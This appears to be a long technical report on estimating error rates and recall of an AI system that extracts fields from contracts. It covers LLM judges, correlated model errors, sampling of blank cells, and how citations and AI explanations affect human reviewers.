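Prediction-powered inference also uses a judge, but it doesn't need the two rates. The judge rates every value, people rate a random sample, and the estimate subtracts the judge's average mistake. With a verdict of 1 for a wrong value and 0 for a right one, the estimator in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) becomes:

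estimated error rate = share of all values that the judge rejects − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) in the sample

If the judge rejects too many values, the share it rejects is too high, and the average difference in the random sample is too high by the same amount. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias on average, however poor the judge is. The method is valid as long as the sample is random, comes from the same batch, and has correct human verdicts. (Reviewers' own mistakes need a separate correction.)

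Suppose the judge rejects 6.0% of the 55,000 minor values. People check 300 random values and find 10 wrong. The judge had rejected 9 of these 10 and also 6 correct values, or 15 in all. It therefore overstated the error rate in the sample by (15 − 10)/300, or 1.7 points, and subtracting this from 6.0% gives an estimate of 4.3%. The sample alone would have given 3.3%. The combined estimate is higher because the judge rejected 5% of the sample but 6% of the batch, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a smaller share of wrong values than the batch.

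When the judge has rated tens of thousands of values, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(d − b²)/m,

where d is the share of the sample on which the judge and the people disagree, b is the average difference between their verdicts, and m is the number of human checks. In the example, d is 7/300 and the standard error is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.0 for the sample alone. That is the same gain as about 120 more random checks, or four hours.

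The judge helps only if d − b² is smaller than p(1 − p), where p is the batch's error rate. At an error rate of 5%, that limit is 4.75%. A judge that accepted everything would disagree with people on 5% of the values, and its d − b² would equal the limit, so it would neither help nor harm. A judge that disagreed with people on 10% would make the estimate less precise than if the company ignored it.

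Prediction-powered inference handles weak judges better than the correction that Choi and colleagues tested. With the hypothetical judge that accepts 74% of wrong answers, it would save about 8% of the human labels, while the correction, which is based on sensitivity, would need more than four times as many as a direct check. The human labels come from a random sample, so they are informative even if the judge contributes almost nothing. The low success rate, 6 of 56 pairs, is therefore evidence against that correction but not against judges in general.

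Newer versions of the method weight the judge's verdicts by how useful they are. Choi and colleagues point out that with few human labels, estimating this weight can itself add a lot of uncertainty. Rare errors cause a similar problem. The estimate in the example rests on seven disagreements, and if there had been none, the formula would have given a standard error of almost zero. The company should use the acceptance plan on the random sample to accept or reject a batch, and keep the combined figure as a better estimate of the error rate.

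### When two models make the same mistake

It is tempting to skip the human check wherever two models agree. That would be safe if models made mistakes independently, but they don't.

*From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026), a November study of facts that language models had extracted from US companies' annual reports, compared two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, with two human readers on a related task. All four judged whether 100 replacement quotations kept the meaning of the originals. The models agreed with each other on 86 quotations and the people on 83. But on 6 of the 86, both people had chosen the same label, which differed from the models'. In five of these, the models and the people gave opposite answers on whether the meaning had changed. A review that covered only the models' disagreements would have missed all six.

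The sample is small, and nobody has compared the judges with people on the extracted disclosures themselves. Easy tests would not have revealed the problem, since both judges rejected all 90 records in which Gun had planted a defect. In his checklist, Gun advises researchers to use agreement between models as a screen, not as validation.

A companion study, *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026), explains why. Each model's output is the true value plus an error shared by all the models and an error of its own. Comparing two outputs cancels the true value and the shared error, so agreement reflects only how much the models' own errors differ.

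The study tested this on a task much like the contract one. Four models read the same selected passages from 15,600 annual reports, under the same rules, to find numerical limits in companies' loan terms, such as a maximum debt ratio. When Gun changed one rule so that loan agreements attached to a report also counted, each model found limits in 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points more of the reports. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, so someone monitoring only agreement would not have noticed the rule's effect.

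Other AI models then read 420 of the reports in full, and Gun settled the cases in which they differed. Of 220 sampled reports in which all four models had found no limit, 16 contained one. Every miss came from a rule that the four models shared. In one report, the sentence with the limit ran across a page break. All four models extracted it correctly, but their quotations left out the page number in the middle, so the software couldn't match them to the text and discarded all four records.

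The models can also share mistakes that no common rule explains. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones make more similar errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

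Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models accept shares a₁ and a₂ of the wrong values, the share that both accept is

a₁a₂ + ρ√(a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of the wrong values and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. At a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%.

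A common remedy is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing different model families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the benefit is small. In the 10% example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 4.2% to 3.3%. Using two models that each accept only 5% of wrong values reduces it to 2.0%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. The company should choose its second model mainly for accuracy on company documents.

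### Sending flagged values to people

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share mistakes, but a second model's rejections are still a good guide to where errors are. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic, in which about 42% of the entries were wrong. A language model judged each entry and proposed a correction for those it rejected. A simulated, error-free reviewer then checked the doubtful and rejected entries first. On one dataset, checking 20% of the entries this way left 90% of the dataset correct, compared with 76% when the reviewer checked the same share of the original entries in random order.

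Some of that saving came from the model's corrections rather than the order of review. When the model rewrote every entry and the reviewer checked them in random order, the reviewer had to check 61% of the entries to reach 90%. More than 97% of the entries that the judge accepted were right, which is good for these datasets, but an error rate of up to 3% could be ten times the company's limit for critical fields. Brunello and colleagues warn that their method relies on the model rarely rejecting a correct entry, and advise users to test this on a small sample of their own data.

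This matters a lot in the contracts table because wrong values are rare. Suppose 2% of the 55,000 minor values are wrong, and the judge rejects 80% of the wrong values and 3% of the right ones. It would flag about 2,500 values, only 35% of them wrong. Even so, reviewers would find 880 errors in 83 hours, while the same number of random checks would find about 50. About 220 errors would remain among the 52,500 unflagged values.

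Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used federal records of known errors to simulate a similar choice for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. States with a payment error rate of 6% or more will soon have to pay part of the benefits themselves, so they want reviewers to correct mistakes before payments go out. The study compared three designs. In ordinary review, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and reviewers search parts of each case, such as earned income. In AI-based review, they check only the discrepancies that an AI system has flagged. In the combined design, they check the flagged discrepancies first, then do ordinary review of the unflagged cases.

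Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below the limit, ordinary review brought 25 and the combined design brought 26. Where ordinary review and the combined design both succeeded, ordinary review typically cost about seven times as much.

No AI system read any cases, so the factor of seven depends on assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags are real, and that a reviewer takes five minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. He assumed that an ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Under these assumptions, an hour spent on flags corrects about 7.7 errors, while an hour of ordinary review corrects at most three parts of a case, even if every part contains an error. The combined design remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when he varied the assumptions one at a time, but only a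 trial with real cases can show how large the advantage is.

The simulation is more informative about the limits of flags. An AI system that reads the case file can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of useful flags while the error rate was still above 6%, and only ordinary review of other cases brought it down. The states also wouldn't rely on flags to measure their error rates, since auditors already examine a random sample of cases every month.

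The company can follow the same rule by sending every flagged value to a person and always having people check a random sample of the unflagged values, counting the errors in that sample separately. In the example, checking 306 unflagged values would take about ten hours and would probably find one or two errors. With one error, the upper limit on the error rate among unflagged values would be about 1.5%. If the judge shared a misreading with the extraction model and 5% of the unflagged values were wrong, the same sample would contain about 15 errors, and the company would know that it could not trust the flags.

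## Finding the facts the extraction missed

Every check so far starts from a value in the table, so nobody has looked at the 30,000 blank cells. Some of them should have a value, such as the 60-day renewal notice in a schedule on page 31.

### Why checking values cannot reveal missing ones

Auditors have the same problem with accounts. If a company leaves some of its bills out of the books, an auditor who samples the recorded bills may find all of them correct. In AS 2315, the PCAOB therefore tells auditors to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. They can sample payments made after year-end to look for unrecorded bills, and shipping documents to look for unrecorded sales.

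For the contracts table, that source is usually the contracts themselves. But if a whole contract never reached the AI system, the contract files may not help. The company could then sample last year's payments to suppliers and check that each supplier has a row in the table.

The accuracy of the extracted values is a poor guide to how many were missed. *LLM_annotate* used a model to list the characters' actions in *Pride and Prejudice* twice, once a chapter at a time and once in passages of about two pages. The developer rated 50 random entries from each list and found little difference in accuracy, but the chapter-by-chapter list had 578 entries and the other had 1,981. Some of the extra entries may be trivial, but the accuracy check could not detect the difference in number.

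Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved a general version of this point. They studied programs that select the relevant items from a large collection, but the argument also works for cells. Two tables could have identical filled cells even if every blank is correct in one table and hides a fact in the other. Someone who checks only filled cells sees the same evidence in both cases, so however many they check, the lowest upper limit they can guarantee for the number of missed facts is the total number of blanks.

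### What recall measures

Recall is the share of the facts in the documents that the table records correctly, or C/G in the earlier notation. A reviewer can estimate precision from the table's entries, but recall also depends on G, the number of facts to be found, which nobody knows without searching the contracts.

People tend to be bad at guessing recall, the share of relevant items a search has found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. The results looked good because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant. Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake high precision for high recall.

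The company should measure recall against the original contracts, because each stage of a pipeline can lose facts. Many systems first search for promising passages and send only those to the model. If the search finds the right passage for 90% of the facts and the model correctly extracts 95% of those, recall is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. Testing only on the retrieved passages would give 95%.

### Searching a sample of the blanks

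In many lawsuits, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, a process called discovery. When there are millions of documents, software ranks them by likely relevance, people read the highest-ranked ones, and the rest stay unread. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones were missed.

The company can do the same with its blanks:

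1. Find out why each cell is blank. Rerun the extraction where the software rejected the model's answer or never sent the model the relevant pages.
2. Finish all changes to the extraction, then draw 300 cells at random from the remaining blanks.
3. Have a reviewer search the whole contract for each field, including schedules and amendments.
4. Record any value found, with its page.
5. Multiply the share of sampled blanks that hid a fact by the total number of blanks.

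Automatic checks can discard correct facts. In the annual reports that Gun studied, one model's answer included 32 quotations about risks, four of which failed an automatic comparison with the source. The software then discarded the whole answer, including correct information about economic shocks. Across 12,398 report sections, this rule left 77.6% with accepted answers from all four models. Accepting each part of an answer separately raised the share to 98.6% for current and past shocks. Anyone who had treated the discarded answers as zeros would have undercounted the shocks.

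Suppose the model left 30,000 fields blank, and the reviewer samples 300 of them and finds that 6 should have had values. That is 2%, which suggests about 600 missed facts. The exact 95% confidence interval is 0.74% to 4.3%, or roughly 220 to 1,300 missed facts.

If 5% of the 70,000 returned values are wrong, 66,500 are right. If we count as missed only the facts the extraction left blank, recall is 66,500/(66,500 + 600), or 99.1%, with a range of about 98.1% to 99.7%.

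This is too optimistic, because a wrong value can also mean a missed fact. The table gives a termination notice of 30 days, so it is missing the contract's true figure of 90 days. If the contracts contain a true value for all 3,500 wrong ones, G is 70,600 and recall is 94.2%. The real figure depends on how many of the wrong values are unsupported, meaning that the contract has no true value. Reviewers can record this when they check the filled cells. Lists also need checking for missing items, because a sample of blanks will never include a cell that names three of a contract's four parties.

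Lawyers have argued about this weakness in court. A hypothetical example in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, shows how large the effect can be. Reviewers have marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and 4 million remain unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Further samples show that only 225,000 of the documents marked relevant are relevant, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are too. Recall is therefore 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

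A consultant who advises plaintiffs chose the numbers in that example, but ACEDS also reports real cases. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, an elusion sample gave a recall estimate of 100%. An expert who reviewed a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing the earlier decisions, estimated 64%. The elusion sample covered only the unread pile, so it missed relevant documents that people had read and rejected. In April 2025, a judge in the US litigation over insulin prices refused to accept an elusion sample alone and required samples from the whole collection.

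The test is also slow because a blank has no citation, so the reviewer has to search the whole contract. Checking 300 blanks at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, compared with 10 hours for 300 filled cells.

Reviewers who know that the system left every cell blank may also expect to find nothing. Mixing in some cells where the system returned a value, with that value hidden, reduces this bias.

### Why rare facts are expensive

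An overall recall of 94% or 99% can hide very low recall for a field that appears in few contracts. Suppose the system found an exclusivity clause in 60 of the 5,000 contracts and left the field blank for the other 4,940. A reviewer searches 300 of those 4,940 contracts and finds no clause. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 4,940, or nearly 50 contracts, could still contain one. Even if all 60 extracted values are right, recall could be as low as 55%.

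To support a claim of recall above 90%, the company would have to show that the extraction missed at most six clauses. That takes about 1,720 searches that find nothing, or nearly 290 hours at ten minutes each. For a field filled in 4,500 contracts, 50 missed facts would lower recall by only about one percentage point.

Sampling blanks separately by field therefore makes sense. Most commercial contracts specify a governing law, so a blank in that field is suspicious, while a blank for exclusivity is usually correct.

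### Extracting again without seeing the AI's output

In blind re-extraction, a person does the AI system's job on a sample of documents:

1. Draw 60 contracts at random.
2. Give a reader each contract and the 20 field definitions, but not the AI system's table.
3. Have the reader fill in every field, with page numbers.
4. Compare the two versions with software and list the differences.
5. Have another person settle each difference from the contract, without knowing which version came from the AI system.
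6. Divide the number of facts the AI system got right by the number of facts that either version got right.

Reading the contracts finds facts the AI system missed, whether it left a blank, entered a wrong value or returned an incomplete list. It also lets reviewers estimate precision. At an hour per contract, the reading takes 60 hours, plus the time to settle differences.

The 60 contracts contain about 360 blanks, or about six per contract. If missed facts cluster moderately within contracts (an intraclass correlation of 0.1), the design effect is 1.5, so the 360 blanks give about as much information as 240 independently sampled ones. Blind re-extraction therefore estimates the number of missed facts behind blanks less precisely than the elusion test. It also takes somewhat more effort, but it covers more kinds of omission.

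Its main weakness is that people miss facts too. Grossman and Cormack cite one study in which human reviewers found an average of 59% of relevant documents, with individual results from 25% to 80%, and another in which the average was 50%. Judging whether a document is relevant is different from looking for a named field, so the company's readers may do better. But if the AI system missed 600 facts and readers would find only 60% of them, the company would estimate only 360 missed facts.

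A second reader would catch some of the others, at nearly twice the cost. The two readers and the AI system may still all miss facts that are hard to find, such as a notice period in a badly scanned schedule, and the comparison will then count them as correct blanks.

### How many blanks a guarantee requires

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also worked out how much searching a guarantee takes. If there are N₀ blanks, and someone searches a random sample of n and finds nothing, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than m facts are missing, provided that

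n ≥ N₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)),

which is roughly 3N₀/m. With 30,000 blanks, it takes 299 searches to support "fewer than 300 missed facts" and about 2,850 to support "fewer than 30".

A cleverer method could do only a little better. Suppose m facts are hidden at random among the blanks. A search of T blanks has at most an mT/N₀ chance of finding any of them. If T is too small, the search will usually find nothing, just as it would if no facts were missing. From this, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a minimum search size for any method that wrongly guarantees "fewer than m" missing facts at most 5% of the time and gives that guarantee at least 95% of the time when nothing is missing. When nothing is missing, such a method has to search at least 0.9N₀/m blanks on average, which is 90 for the 300-fact limit and 900 for the 30-fact limit. This holds even if the method chooses each cell based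 on earlier results and someone has checked every filled cell.

In their worked example, a program selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences as relevant, and a reviewer reads 300 of the 70,000 it rejected. If none of the 300 is relevant, the upper limit on missed sentences is 853 at 97.5% confidence. Finding one relevant sentence raises the limit by about half, to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668.

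Estimating recall also requires a sample of the selected sentences. If 100 out of 500 are relevant, then probably about 6,000 of the 30,000 selected sentences are relevant, with a lower limit of 4,983. Combining this with the upper limit of 853 missed sentences shows only that recall is at least 85%, even though the reviewer found no missed sentences.

These guarantees hold only if the company finalizes the extraction method before it sees the audit results. Suppose the reviewer finds six missed renewal notices among the 300 blanks, all in schedules. The company instructs the model to read schedules, reruns it, and all six appear. The original sample now contains no missed facts, but because the company wrote the new instruction to catch those six, this is little evidence about facts the model missed for other reasons, such as poor scans.

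A company can still use the six misses to improve the extraction, but it then needs a fresh random sample of blanks to test the new version. This is true even if nobody looks at the individual misses, because knowing that one version failed the audit can influence the next.

The company can also compare several versions if it fixes them all in advance and uses a stricter test. To claim "less than 1% of the blanks hide a fact" for each of ten versions, with 95% confidence in all ten claims together, it needs 528 clean searches per version instead of 299.

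The calculations assume that searchers never overlook a fact. If they find at least 80% of the facts in the blanks they search, dividing the upper limit by 0.8 corrects for the facts they miss, so the 1,300 in the contracts example becomes about 1,600. However, it is hard to know that 80% is a safe minimum.

### Asking an AI judge what is missing

The company could try to avoid this work by giving a second model the contract and the table and asking whether anything is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models in this role, called judges, on medical notes. AI scribes draft these notes from recordings of consultations, and a judge compares each note with the transcript. The tests included a judge that the researchers run commercially.

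One experiment tested eight AI judge designs on pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. In 293 pairs, a fact had been removed from one note, and in 202 a fact had been added or altered. Each judge was scored on how often it rated the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counting half, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. Physicians in an earlier experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the gap may be specific to AI judges.

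In practice, a judge sees one note, without a correct version to compare it with. The design that ranked the pairs best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Fox and colleagues then tried five kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | What happened with omissions |
|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | Ranking improved by about 5 points, but false alarms rose from 1.5–8.9% to 5.7–32.1% |
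| Ask for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no | Ranking improved by about 5 points, but the judges flagged fewer flawed notes |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | Ranking improved by about 4 points, with no usable detection |
| Tell the judge explicitly to report omissions | Detection rose from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms at 12.1% |
| Let software rewrite the prompt automatically | The best result gained 5.2 points on the notes used to choose it and lost 2.3 on new ones |

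None of these gave useful detection with false alarms at or below 10%, the highest rate the researchers considered practical. They attribute the failure to omissions leaving no text in the note to check. A judge can compare an invented drug allergy with the transcript, but can't do the same for an allergy the note leaves out.

A procedure with separate steps worked better. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another step grades how serious each fact is, and a judge checks whether the note contains each one. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with 2.7% false alarms. Using a single prompt to have a model list and check the facts itself caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, once the model had enough room to reason. This cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps.

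Both methods still missed most omissions and almost always failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. On real notes from commercial scribes, the same rules flagged 22% and 44% of notes that an earlier review had cleared, although some of those flags may have been correct. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that no independent clinicians have labelled the omissions in their benchmark.

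The procedure that worked is close to blind re-extraction by machine, and the company can copy it with little work. A second model extracts the 20 fields without seeing the table, and people check every blank where it finds a value. Suppose it finds values in 1,000 of the 30,000 blanks, and 400 prove correct. Checking all 1,000 takes about 33 hours because each value comes with a citation. Finding 400 missed facts by searching random blanks would take more than 3,000 hours. If the table had 600 missed facts, 200 remain among the other 29,000 blanks. The second model may have missed them for the same reasons as the first, so the company still needs to check a random sample of those blanks. A sample of 300 would contain about two missed facts.

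## How visible citations change the way reviewers check

Filled cells are quicker to check than blank ones because a citation leads straight to a clause. People disagree about whether citations also help reviewers catch errors. Some expect reviewers to catch more because opening the source takes so little effort that they will do it every time, while others expect them to catch fewer because a value with a clause number beside it looks as if someone has already checked it.

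Both effects can occur at once. The detection rate is the share of wrong values that reviewers recognise as wrong, and it depends on how often they open the source and on how well they judge what they find there:

d = o × d₁ + (1 − o) × d₀

Here o is the share of wrong values whose source the reviewer opens, d₁ is the detection rate when the source is open, and d₀ is the detection rate when it is not. In the contracts table d₀ is probably close to zero, since nobody can tell from "30 days" alone that the contract requires 90. If reviewers open the sources for half of the wrong values and recognise 80% of the errors they see there, they catch only about 40% of the wrong values.

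### Judging a value with the source open

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran the experiment closest to the contract check. A language model filled in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers also had the model write a plausible wrong answer for every field. They then asked 162 people to judge 15 answers each, about 30% of which were wrong.

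A third of the participants could open the full article as a PDF. Another third saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the field name and the answer. The rest saw an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
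| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The explanation seems to save almost half the time and reduce accuracy slightly, though the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The acceptance rates are more worrying, because the explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were right.

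These figures imply a detection rate for each group. If s is the share of right answers that people accepted and d is the detection rate, then

accuracy = 0.7s + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7s + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes s and gives

d = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

With the full article, the detection rate is (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 74%. It is about 81% with passages and 41% with the explanation. By the same equations, people wrongly rejected about 9% of right answers with the full article, 16% with passages and 2% with the explanation.

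People who read an AI explanation missed about six in ten wrong answers. When Irons and colleagues compared the groups directly on wrong answers, the explanation group did much worse than either of the others. The gap between 74% and 81% is far smaller and may be due to chance.

Overall accuracy hides the problem because the explanation group rarely rejected a right answer, and most answers were right. Wrong values are rarer in a contracts table, so accuracy would hide even more of the problem there. Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 contract values, 50 of them wrong.

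| | Full document | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong values caught, out of 50 | 37 | 40 | 20 |
| Right values rejected, out of 950 | 87 | 151 | 18 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 84% | 95% |
| Reviewer's time | 12.7 hours | 9.2 hours | 7.1 hours |

The group that caught the fewest errors would look the most accurate, though someone who accepted everything unread would also score 95%. Passages also add rechecking time. If a second person spent two minutes on every rejected value, that would take about 6.4 hours with passages and 4.1 with the full document. The difference would use up about two of the three and a half hours that the passages saved.

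For simple fields, such as the study's location, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. For fields that required a list or a summary, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation and somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though the latter difference could be chance. On these harder fields, the explanation group accepted far more answers than the others, and the passages group accepted the fewest. Irons and colleagues suspect that people rejected an answer when the passages did not contain enough to confirm it. They call these findings preliminary because they looked for the patterns after the main analysis.

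For the company, governing law is like the simple fields, and a liability cap with several exceptions is like the harder ones.

The rates themselves probably won't carry over to contracts. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and experienced contract reviewers may be harder to persuade. Someone who sees a wrong answer every three or four items is also likely to stay more alert than someone who sees one in every 20 or 50. Some errors were easy to spot, such as a study located in Canada instead of Scotland. A notice period taken from the wrong clause is much harder to spot, because the number does appear in the contract.

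The explanation group also had an unusually misleading aid. Their instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong. In fact, the model was asked to defend the answer, though it sometimes concluded that the answer was wrong. A model asked to look for errors might help more, so the 41% applies best to systems that justify their own output.

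The experiment's biggest limitation is that it measures how people judge once they have the source open and cannot show how often they would open it. Irons and colleagues dropped a participant's results for an article if that person never opened the PDF or, in the other two groups, opened the supporting text for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced anyone who lost two or more articles this way.

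### How often people open the source

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI assistant that was wrong half the time. Half of the answers came with three links to web pages. People clicked at least one link for only 318 of these 1,232 answers (26%). 189 people never clicked, and 45 clicked whenever links appeared.

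Even so, the links helped. When the assistant was wrong and gave no explanation, 31.8% of people reached the right answer when they had links, compared with 21.8% when they didn't. Most of the gain came from people who used the links.

| When the assistant's answer was wrong | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No links offered | 19.5% |
| Links offered, none clicked | 24.2% |
| Links offered, at least one clicked | 37.0% |

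These figures combine answers with and without an explanation. People who didn't click did no worse than people without links, so there is no sign in this experiment that unopened citations made anyone less careful. But people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Clicking also roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes.

The links still made people more confident than they should have been. When the assistant was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence in the final answer was 5.4 out of 7 with links and 4.9 without. More than six in ten of the people who clicked got the answer wrong. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people answer incorrectly, and the links led to whole web pages, so a reviewer who is taken straight to the right clause has an easier task.

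*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that citations reassure people. In the study, 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random, taken from answers to other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, although relevant ones raised it more. One citation raised trust as much as five.

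Citations appeared only as bracketed numbers, and participants had to hover over them to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Until they did, a random citation looked exactly like a real one. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked, and when the citations they checked were random, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations.

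People who already have doubts may check more, or checking may create doubt, and the experiment can't separate the two. It also measured trust, not whether people noticed errors. The useful result for the company is that a bare clause number can make a value more convincing while few people look up the clause.

People rarely open sources in ordinary use either. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) studied how a panel of people used Google and found that they very rarely clicked the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. They clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one, although the two kinds of page answer different kinds of question.

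The way citations are displayed changes how people look at sources, but has little effect on how often they open them. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) tracked the mouse movements of people who wrote essays with an AI assistant. Participants moved the mouse over source cards about 27 times each when the cards were below the answer and 24 times when they were beside it. They did so about 4 times when they had to expand a list to see a source, and 5 times when they had to hover over a number. In every design, participants clicked through to a source less than once on average. Some of the mouse movements must have been accidental, since visible cards take up more of the screen.

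*Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared the same kinds of display and measured reading time. Reading sessions were longest when sources appeared below the answer, averaging 11.65 seconds. That is too short to read a contract clause and compare it with a field definition.

These participants were looking for information, whereas the company pays its reviewers to check it. Reviewers will probably open far more than 10% or 26% of the sources, but the company shouldn't assume that they open all of them. It can show the clause on the same screen as the value so that reviewers don't have to open the source to see it.

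### Who questions an answer

Differences between people may matter as much as the display. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They used a language model to classify each user's next message, for example as checking ("What is your source?") or challenging ("the notice says Monday"). Of the 368,644 replies to answers that the user could have checked, 28.7% checked or challenged the answer.

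The chatbots often referred to a source without giving the user anything to check. About 32% of these answers used phrases such as "research shows" or "according to the report", but only 1.3% contained a web address.

Users were more likely to check or challenge answers that included a web address. After adjusting for topic, length, platform and other differences, checking was 1.73 times as likely, relative to moving on, as it was after other answers, and challenging was 1.86 times as likely. Phrases that expressed uncertainty had much weaker associations, at 1.10 and 1.04. This doesn't prove that links cause people to check, since people may get more links on the subjects they care most about. The records also leave out clicks, so a user who followed a link, was satisfied and moved on would count as accepting the answer.

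Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the top tenth had checking or challenging in more than 70% of those exchanges. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in clicks, where most people never clicked and a minority clicked every time. If the company's reviewers differ as much, the team's average could hide one person who approves values without looking.

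### Explanations, warning colours and disclaimers

Kim and colleagues also tested explanations, which made people more likely to agree with the assistant whether it was right or wrong. When the assistant was right and there were no links, an explanation raised the share of people who answered correctly from 67.2% to 78.2%. When it was wrong, an explanation lowered that share from 21.8% to 17.2% without links and from 31.8% to 23.1% with them.

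Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People reached the right answer 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it was consistent. A fluent, consistent explanation of a wrong value is therefore the most dangerous, and better models are likely to write more of them.

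Irons and colleagues use older research on automation to explain the difference between passages and explanations. A tool that only gathers information usually helps people, while a tool that also recommends a decision makes them less likely to notice when it is wrong. They cite earlier fact-checking research in which people accepted more false claims when a language model wrote a supporting explanation. Asking the model to argue both sides may reduce this effect but does not eliminate it.

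Software can also flag values that look wrong for reviewers. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with statistical statements about visitors to an online shop. Each of its two experiments had 90 participants whose jobs involved data analysis. Some saw only the statements, some also saw the code behind them, and some saw a panel with the steps of the calculation, such as which visitors it included. Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

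In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong, and the panel marked the errors in red.

| Average rating | Steps of the calculation | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right statements | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Wrong statements | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

The panel's excellent results mostly show that people believe a warning, because the software had already found the errors and coloured them red. The code group is closer to the contract reviewers' situation, since they had the evidence without any warning. On average they could not decide whether the wrong statements were accurate, and one of them wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs".

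In the first experiment, all ten statements were right, and the panel and the code both raised ratings from about 0.9 to about 2.5. Law and colleagues did not test a wrong statement whose panel had no red marks. A reviewer faces that case whenever the extraction system and any second model both miss an error.

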